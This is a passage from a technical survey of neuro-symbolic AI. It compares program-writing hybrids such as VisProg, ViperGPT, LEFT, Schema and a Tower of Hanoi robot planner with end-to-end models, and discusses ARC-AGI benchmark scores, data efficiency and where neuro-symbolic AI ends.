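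Other hybrids split the work within a single task instead of combining two finished systems. In *NSA* (Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda, 2026), a transformer proposes a few operations that might be relevant, and a symbolic search assembles the program from them. If a DSL has 100 operations and a program uses three, there are a million possible sequences, but only 1,000 if the transformer narrows the choice to ten. The search fails if the transformer leaves out an operation that the program needs. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) applies the vector methods used on Raven's matrices to ARC, with programs that act on objects and a purpose-built DSL.

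### The scores in late 2026

Large language models have now nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's *Results* as of November 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games with unknown rules.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
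| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | 74.0 | 23.5 | – |

These are general models, and none of the leading scores depends on a separate program-search system built for ARC. The price per task has also fallen about a millionfold. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $20,000 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89% on the same benchmark for $0.02 per task.

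The Kaggle contest is a different kind of test because its systems must run offline within strict limits on computing. Faisal and EconoTimes both report that Yi-Chia Chen won it in 2026 with 91.25% on the private set. Four teams passed the organisers' target of 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

Program search was therefore a good way to solve ARC only until language models could solve it alone. On the first two tests, a hybrid can now be only a few points more accurate than the best models. It could still cost less, or be better at showing people the rule it used.

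### Games with hidden rules

The task is larger in ARC-AGI-3, where a program plays a game without instructions or a stated goal. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out by trial what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the program needs with the number people need when they first see the game.

Several systems have a language model write the game's rules as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model groups cells into objects, writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, and compares the predictions with everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, it rewrites the program. Once the program works, the system can try out plans in it without using up actions in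 the real game.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. The network was the same in both cases, so the 82-point gain must come from how Schema used it. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers replayed games at a higher setting when the first result was below 80 and kept the better score. They also measured the score themselves, on games that anyone can study. Even so, neither of these is likely to explain most of such a large gain.

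Similar systems on ARC Prize's community leaderboard vary a great deal. All these scores are for the public games and come from the developers.

| System | How it uses programs | Score (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | tests a program of the game and plans with it | 100.0 | $2,986 |
| baseline1 | builds and checks a Python model, then plans with it | 99.0 | $400 |
| OPINE-World | one agent plays while another rewrites the program | 78.4 | $1,040 |
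| DreamTeam | six agents share and revise one program | 38.1 | $18,000 |
| Polyphony | keeps rules and plans as readable Python files | 19.8 | $115 |

An executable model of the game is not enough on its own. DreamTeam had one, but it spent 45 times as much as baseline1 and got less than half the score. Some of the difference may come from the systems' language models, which improved quickly between DreamTeam's entry in May and baseline1's in July.

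By September, a language model could match the best of these scores without an external program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games for about $19,000. While playing, it wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did.

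Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for neuro-symbolic AI, regards this as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he stresses that the model explicitly creates and uses symbolic models of the world, but adds that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. Whether Astra counts as a hybrid depends on what the symbolic part has to do. Astra writes symbols that people can read, as a hybrid does, but the same neural network writes the rules and applies them, so its moves may not follow from the rules it wrote. In Schema, a computer runs the program, so the system can detect when a wrong rule produces a wrong prediction.

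A person who reads only the notes is likely to miss much of what these models use to win. ARC Prize tested models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, which uses an adapter from the model's provider, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with only the notes and 98.6% with the hidden reasoning too. Faisal reports similar gaps for later models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and 100%, and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8% and 97.5%.

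## Large pretrained models combined with programs

In most of the hybrids described so far, researchers trained the neural part for one task, such as reading digits or recognising cubes. Large pretrained models can now do much of this work without further training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, a 2025 position paper by Stein, Naik and colleagues, therefore proposes replacing the trained network with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data from the internet. A person prompts the model to name the symbols in the input, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them. To add handwritten digits, for instance, a person gives the model five labelled examples and then one image at a time. The model outputs a digit for each image, and the program adds the digits.

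### Three arguments against training from scratch

Stein and colleagues compared such prompted hybrids with Scallop and ISED, two frameworks that train a network through a program. The table gives the best score for each kind of system.

| Task | Trained hybrid (%) | Prompted hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 |
| Handwritten arithmetic formulas | 96.6 | 71.0 |
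| Family relationships described in a text | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| Plant species from a picture of a leaf | 82.3 | 50.9 |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0 | 90.0 |

Their first argument, the "compute pitfall", is that training a specialised network brings less benefit as pretrained models grow. On CLEVR, the prompted hybrid scored 25% using Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, 65% with 7 billion and 90% with 72 billion. But the trained hybrids won three of the five comparisons, and Scallop's 75% on CLEVR is a weak baseline, since the Concept Learner had reached 98.9% with a tenth of the pictures. Small errors in perception also add up. If errors are independent, 86% accuracy on sums of five digits implies about 97% on single digits, compared with 99.5% for Scallop.

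The "data pitfall" is that a network trained on one dataset learns its peculiarities. In one example, the last of five digits looks like a 1 but is labelled 2. Scallop answered 2 and Google's Gemini answered 1, and Stein and colleagues suspect that Scallop's network had memorised the image. Their test with noisy pictures is stronger evidence of the pitfall. A little noise lowered the trained hybrid's score on the formulas by 21 points and the prompted hybrid's by only 6. The trained hybrid would still have led on the formulas because it started far ahead, but on the digit sums it fell below the prompted one.

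The "program pitfall" is symbol hallucination, where a trained hybrid reaches the right answer from symbols that do not match the input. Stein and colleagues checked Scallop's symbols on the questions that Scallop got right and the prompted hybrid got wrong. The symbols were correct for 14% of these questions on CLEVR, 16% on the leaves and none on the family texts. These percentages exclude questions that both systems got right, so Scallop's symbols may be much better overall. The leaf figure is also uncertain because it is based on ten people's judgements of 45 of Scallop's labels, and they often disagreed with one another. They rejected about 60% of the labels for leaf edges and shapes.

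Stein and colleagues still want to keep the program. When Gemini had to answer CLEVR questions by writing out its reasoning in words, its accuracy was lower and less stable than when a program did the reasoning. On the family texts, as the number of steps grew, its accuracy fell behind the hybrid's, which stayed high. However, people had supplied the programs for all five tasks. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and writing the program as the main unsolved problem, and show ChatGPT writing incorrect code for a CLEVR question.

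### Language models that write the program

Two earlier systems had already used a language model to write programs. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, which gives GPT-3 up to 24 sample questions with hand-written programs, followed by a new question about a picture. GPT-3 writes a program to answer the new question without seeing the picture. Each line calls one of 20 modules, including an object detector, a network that answers simple questions about pictures, and ordinary functions for cropping and counting. To find out whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them and checks that part for a small truck.

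ViperGPT, which Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) built on the code-writing model Codex, produces ordinary Python. One of their examples is a photograph of two children and some muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Slightly shortened, the program is:

`muffins = image.find("muffin")`

`kids = image.find("kid")`

`return len(muffins) // len(kids)`

Codex gets the question and a description of the available functions, but not the picture. It has to infer that "fair" calls for division, a meaning nobody had programmed. Python then runs the code Codex writes. The first line calls a pretrained detector, which returns eight image patches with muffins, and the second returns two patches with children. The last line divides eight by two and returns 4.

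If the detector had missed one muffin, the program would have returned 3 with no sign of an error. A person could find the mistake by looking at the seven patches, but Python cannot correct it.

Neither system uses answers to learn to write programs, so neither needs the Concept Learner's curriculum or program search. The table compares each system's scores with those of the main network its programs call, used alone, and with those of systems trained for the task.

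| System and task | With program (%) | Main network alone (%) | Trained for the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg, questions about photographs (GQA) | 50.5 | 47.8 | – |
| VisProg, statements about pairs of photographs | 62.4 | – | 76.3 |
| ViperGPT, questions about photographs (GQA) | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| ViperGPT, finding a described object | 72.0 | 55.0 | 94.0 |
| ViperGPT, questions that need outside knowledge | 51.9 | 45.9 | 58.8 |

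Adding programs helped in every case where the comparison is possible, but by only about three points on GQA. VisProg's gain there depended on the sample programs given to GPT-3. With randomly chosen samples and one program per question, it scored 48.2%, hardly better than the network alone. Hand-picking the samples raised the score to 50.0%, and taking a vote among five programs per question helped about as much. Systems trained for the task scored far higher than any of these.

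VisProg also provides evidence that people can use a program's steps to get better results. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected the steps for about 100 examples of each task and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the examples. For two other tasks, they tested whether the steps could help users reword an instruction, for instance by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". New wordings raised the score for labelling objects from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100, and accuracy in editing pictures from 59.8% to 66.4%. Gupta and Kembhavi did not test how much rewording helped people who had not seen the steps, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

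### LEFT, a program with concepts that can learn

VisProg and ViperGPT rely on ready-made vision models, which may not exist for material such as 3D scans or recordings of human movement. LEFT (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023, *What's Left?*) keeps the language model but makes the concepts trainable. GPT-3.5 translates a question into first-order logic, a formal language with expressions such as "there is an x that is a sphere". If the question contains "beside", GPT-3.5 also specifies that the word relates two objects. LEFT then creates a small network that scores pairs of objects and learns what "beside" means from answers to questions.

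As in the Concept Learner, every logical operation has a soft version. For instance, the probability that two counts s₁ and s₂ are equal is

σ(8 · (0.25 − |s₁ − s₂|))

This is 0.88 if the counts match exactly and 0.002 if they differ by one.

LEFT needs neither a hand-made DSL for each kind of data nor a list of attributes, so its results help to show how much the Concept Learner's results depended on having such a list.

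| System | CLEVR, 10% of the data (%) | 25% (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LEFT | 94.1 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| MAC | 67.3 | 94.0 | 98.9 |

With 10% of the data, LEFT trailed the Concept Learner by about five points and led the end-to-end network MAC by 27. Hsu and colleagues attribute the five-point gap to the Concept Learner's built-in knowledge that every concept belongs to one of four attributes and that, for example, nothing is both red and blue. They credit program-based reasoning with most of the lead over MAC. The comparison is confounded, though, because LEFT's parser also benefited from GPT-3.5's pretraining.

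LEFT's advantage depended on training data being scarce. On the task of finding a described object in a 3D scan, LEFT scored 41.0% with 0.5% of the training data, while the best end-to-end network scored 17.2%. With all the data, LEFT scored 62.0% and an end-to-end network scored 67.0%, although that network chose among fewer classes of object.

Hsu and colleagues also tested LEFT on three new kinds of task with CLEVR pictures, including one modelled on Raven's matrices. LEFT scored between 75% and 94% on these tasks, VisProg between 27% and 51%, and ViperGPT between 4% and 34%. On the Raven-style task, only 40% of ViperGPT's programs ran. Only LEFT had been trained on CLEVR, so the result shows the value of trained concepts more than that of logic. On CLEVR questions written by people, LEFT scored 69.8%, while an end-to-end network scored 81.7%. About 11% of LEFT's programs for these questions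 failed to run.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) takes a similar approach with VisProg, training the vision models that VisProg's programs call. It also brings back a curriculum, starting with programs that call a vision model once and ending with programs that call one four times.

### Programs compared with direct answers

Vision-language models have improved greatly since 2023, so it is unclear whether a program still adds anything to what they can do alone. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) reports scores that allow a fairly direct comparison. In one condition, a model was given a picture and a question and answered directly. In the other, the same model was given only the question and wrote a program that called an object detector, a depth estimator and a model that answers questions about parts of the picture.

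| Model | 3D sizes and distances: direct / program (%) | Spatial questions for robots: direct / program (%) | Counting: direct / program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 / 38.0 | 57.9 / 56.6 | 84.7 / 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 / 37.0 | 60.9 / 57.0 | 88.6 / 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.5 / 43.6 | 59.6 / 55.7 | 77.6 / 65.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 22.7 / 32.0 | 39.9 / 58.3 | 71.5 / 66.2 |

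Programs made all four models better at judging 3D sizes and worse at counting. Judging size takes several exact steps. If a table and a sofa are both 100 pixels high in a picture, but the table is two metres away and the sofa four, the sofa is about twice as tall. A program can multiply height in pixels by distance, whereas a model that answers directly may compare only the pixels, as GPT-5 did with a coffee table and a sofa in one of the researchers' examples.

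Counting takes one step of perception and almost no reasoning, so the detector limits how accurate the program can be. Marsili and Gkioxari confirmed this with their system VALOR, in which a small language model writes the programs. They retrained the detector on bounding boxes that another AI model had checked, then ran the same programs again. Counting accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still well below Gemini's accuracy when it answered directly.

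VALOR scored 44.0% on 3D sizes and 69.5% on the spatial questions, more than any model in the table. But the 3D test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. VALOR also used GPT-5 mini, a newer vision-language model than the rivals, as one of its tools. On the same 3D test, VisProg scored 17.8% and ViperGPT 25.5%. By 2025, both had fallen behind GPT-4o's direct answers.

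These systems write the whole program before seeing any result. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent that writes a few lines of Python, looks at the output, such as the outline of a detected object, and then decides what to compute next. Using Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, the agent averaged 59.9% over 20 tests of spatial reasoning, 11.2 points more than an earlier agent with tools.

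The benefit was less consistent when Cho and colleagues applied the same method to a much larger model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Code raised its score from 57.2% to 66.1% on SPAR-Bench and from 72.9% to 76.7% on BLINK. It made no difference on ViewSpatial, and it lowered the score on SpatialTree from 65.1% to 60.0%. On the 3D test where programs had helped all four older models, Qwen3.5 scored 57.0% without code and 55.1% with it. The two studies may have used different selections of questions, but the newer model had apparently learned to do much of what the older ones needed a program for. The largest gains from code came on videos and on questions that combine several views of a scene, where the answer depends on a long series of geometric steps.

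*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) reports that programs built on a vision-language model's perceptions beat direct prompting mainly on logically complex tasks. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several earlier record scores on BLINK came from methods without tools. VisProg and ViperGPT were also limited by their fixed set of modules, which *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) contrasts with newer systems that write their own tools for each question.

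### A robot that plays Tower of Hanoi

One of the most widely reported recent results in favour of hybrids comes from robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is an end-to-end network that turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. The task was a simulated version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one.

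In the hybrid, a classical planner computes the sequence of moves. A detector then locates the blocks in the camera images, and small neural networks carry out each move. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct plan as step-by-step instructions, such as picking up the blue block.

| | Hybrid | VLA | VLA with plan |
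|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50 single moves | 300, half of them whole games | the same 300, with step-by-step commands |
| Knowledge of the rules | inferred from labelled and linked moves | inferred from recordings | contained in the correct plan |
| Success, single move (%) | 99.0 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| Success, three blocks (%) | 95.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Success, four blocks (%) | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
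| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The difference in training data is larger than the number of demonstrations suggests. A three-block game takes seven moves, so the 150 whole games alone contained 1,050 moves. That is 21 times as many as the hybrid was trained on, and its training data included no whole games.

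But the hybrid had help that the plain VLA lacked. People had labelled the steps in its demonstrations, and the data also showed which moves could follow which. A logic solver used this information to work out the conditions and effects of each move. The hybrid also had a separately trained block detector, a ready-made planner and a design that split the task into moves and showed each network only the relevant blocks. The plain VLA had the advantage of pretraining on other robot tasks.

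The single-move scores suggest that the large gap on three blocks has little to do with planning. If each move succeeds 87% of the time and errors are independent, all seven moves succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, close to the VLA's 34%. The same calculation gives 0.99⁷ = 93% for the hybrid, which scored 95%. This is only a rough check, because the VLA's failures clustered early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also conclude that the VLA mostly failed by missing its targets rather than by choosing the wrong moves. Better motor control would therefore close much of the gap, even without a symbolic planner.

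The four-block game gives better evidence about generalisation. It takes 15 moves, so if motor errors were the only problem, the VLA would have succeeded about 12% of the time, but it never did. Both VLAs appeared to repeat the three-block routine. That routine starts by putting the top block on the right platform, but the four-block game requires the middle one. The version with a correct plan made the same mistake, so adding a planner to a network is not enough if the network does not follow the plan.

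Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while training the VLA took about 40 hours and 81 times as much energy. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* rounds the hybrid's training energy to 1% of the VLA's. During three-block games, the VLA used about ten times as much energy per attempt as the hybrid and, because it often failed, about 27 times as much per success. None of these figures includes the energy used to pretrain π0.

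Tufts attributes the low scores to "standard VLAs", but Duggan and colleagues tested only one, with default settings. One of these settings converts movement data in a way unsuitable for their recordings, though they report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, concludes more broadly that language models are an inefficient way to plan. Duggan and colleagues did test three vision-language models as planners. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan for 84% of the puzzles and an invalid one for the rest, while the other two, both small models, never produced a valid plan.

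Tower of Hanoi is nearly ideal for a symbolic planner, since it has few objects, exact rules and no unexpected events. Results on household tasks are more relevant to robots in general. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model gathers the facts needed for a task, and a symbolic search finds the plan. This hybrid completed 94.5% to 99.5% of the tasks in one simulated household and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, far more than the same kind of model acting directly.

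Plain VLAs can also become much better at long tasks through practice. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports a pilot study of what happened after the first step in LIBERO-Long, a simulated test with several steps per task. A hybrid completed 57.9% of the tasks, while two kinds of end-to-end model completed 25.0% and 40.9%. But in *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a VLA without a symbolic planner from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Long. This is stronger evidence against the claim that long tasks need symbols than against the claim that symbols save data, because the training required many practice runs.

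### How to count pretraining data

VisProg needed very little new data for GQA, as Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for only 31 questions. But it also depends on the text GPT-3 learned from and the labelled pictures used to train its vision models. Someone who already has access to a pretrained model needs to know only how much more data a new task will require. A scientific claim about how efficiently a design learns should also count the pretraining data, just as it should count the 5,000 pictures the Concept Learner learned from.

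A middle course is to spread the pretraining data over all the tasks that the model serves. If P examples went into pretraining, the model serves K tasks, and each task needs n further examples, the average per task is

P/K + n

Suppose P is one billion, n is 10, and a specialised hybrid would need 5,000 examples for each task. The pretrained model then uses less data per task only if it serves more than about 200,000 tasks. A general model with very many users might serve that many, but a model a laboratory pretrains for one purpose will not. The formula also counts all examples equally, although a sentence from the internet costs far less to collect than a robot demonstration.

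When pretraining is counted, the robot comparison becomes more favourable to the hybrid, because pretraining adds far more to π0's side. Stein and colleagues' comparison becomes less favourable to prompting, since Scallop's network could learn the digits from a small dataset. Their argument is about what a new task requires of someone who can already use a foundation model. They accept that training may still be necessary in specialised fields with little pretraining data, and that small specialised models are useful where computing power is limited.

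Both sides of a comparison should use the same pretrained model to isolate what the program contributes. The scores with and without programs for GPT-4o and the other three models come close to this, but they measure accuracy at only one amount of training data. A test of data efficiency also has to vary that amount, as Hsu and colleagues did with LEFT.

A pretrained model may also have seen the test during training. Stein and colleagues prompted models released years after CLEVR and the MNIST digits became public, so some of the high scores could reflect memorisation. Marsili and Gkioxari tried to avoid this problem in their main comparison by choosing direct-answer models released before the tests, though they also report results for the newer GPT-5 mini.

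### Where neuro-symbolic AI ends

Many language models can now write and run code, and some work with proof checkers, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Researchers disagree about whether such combinations are neuro-symbolic.

On a broad definition, large pretrained models combined with programs are neuro-symbolic, because they have a neural network and an explicit symbolic part that work together. Marra and colleagues write that symbolic methods are already central to the development of leading models, both as tools and as a source of training signals. Their examples include AlphaProof and agents that combine a language model with the proof checker Lean. Stein and colleagues also count OpenAI's and Google's tools for running code as neuro-symbolic.

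Mao and colleagues define a neuro-symbolic concept more narrowly. It must have parameters, a program that specifies how it combines with other concepts, and a neural part that connects it to what the system perceives or does. "Orange", for example, consists of a filter operation and a learned embedding that picks out orange objects. The Concept Learner and LEFT fit this definition. A language model that writes a proof for Lean does not, because its knowledge of each concept in the proof is not stored in a separate part that people could inspect or reuse.

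The choice of definition affects all three claims about hybrids. Under the broad definition, hybrids include some of the most capable AI systems, but hybrids in general cannot be called data-efficient, because the neural parts of these systems learned from vast amounts of data. In these systems, only the steps that the code or the proof checker carries out are interpretable, not the network's choice of what to write. The claim that hybrids generalise better has more support, since Python divides seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, but this helps only if the network writes the right program.

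Running a program and checking a proof also offer different kinds of assurance. Python will run the muffin program even if it misses some of the muffins, while a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the proof checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Under the narrower definition, the claims are easier to test and the evidence for data efficiency is stronger, but most of that evidence comes from small worlds such as CLEVR. This definition also excludes AlphaProof and language models that run code, so their successes no longer count in favour of hybrids. Advocates can reasonably use either definition, but they cannot combine the achievements of systems that fit only the broad one with the low data needs of systems that fit the narrow one.
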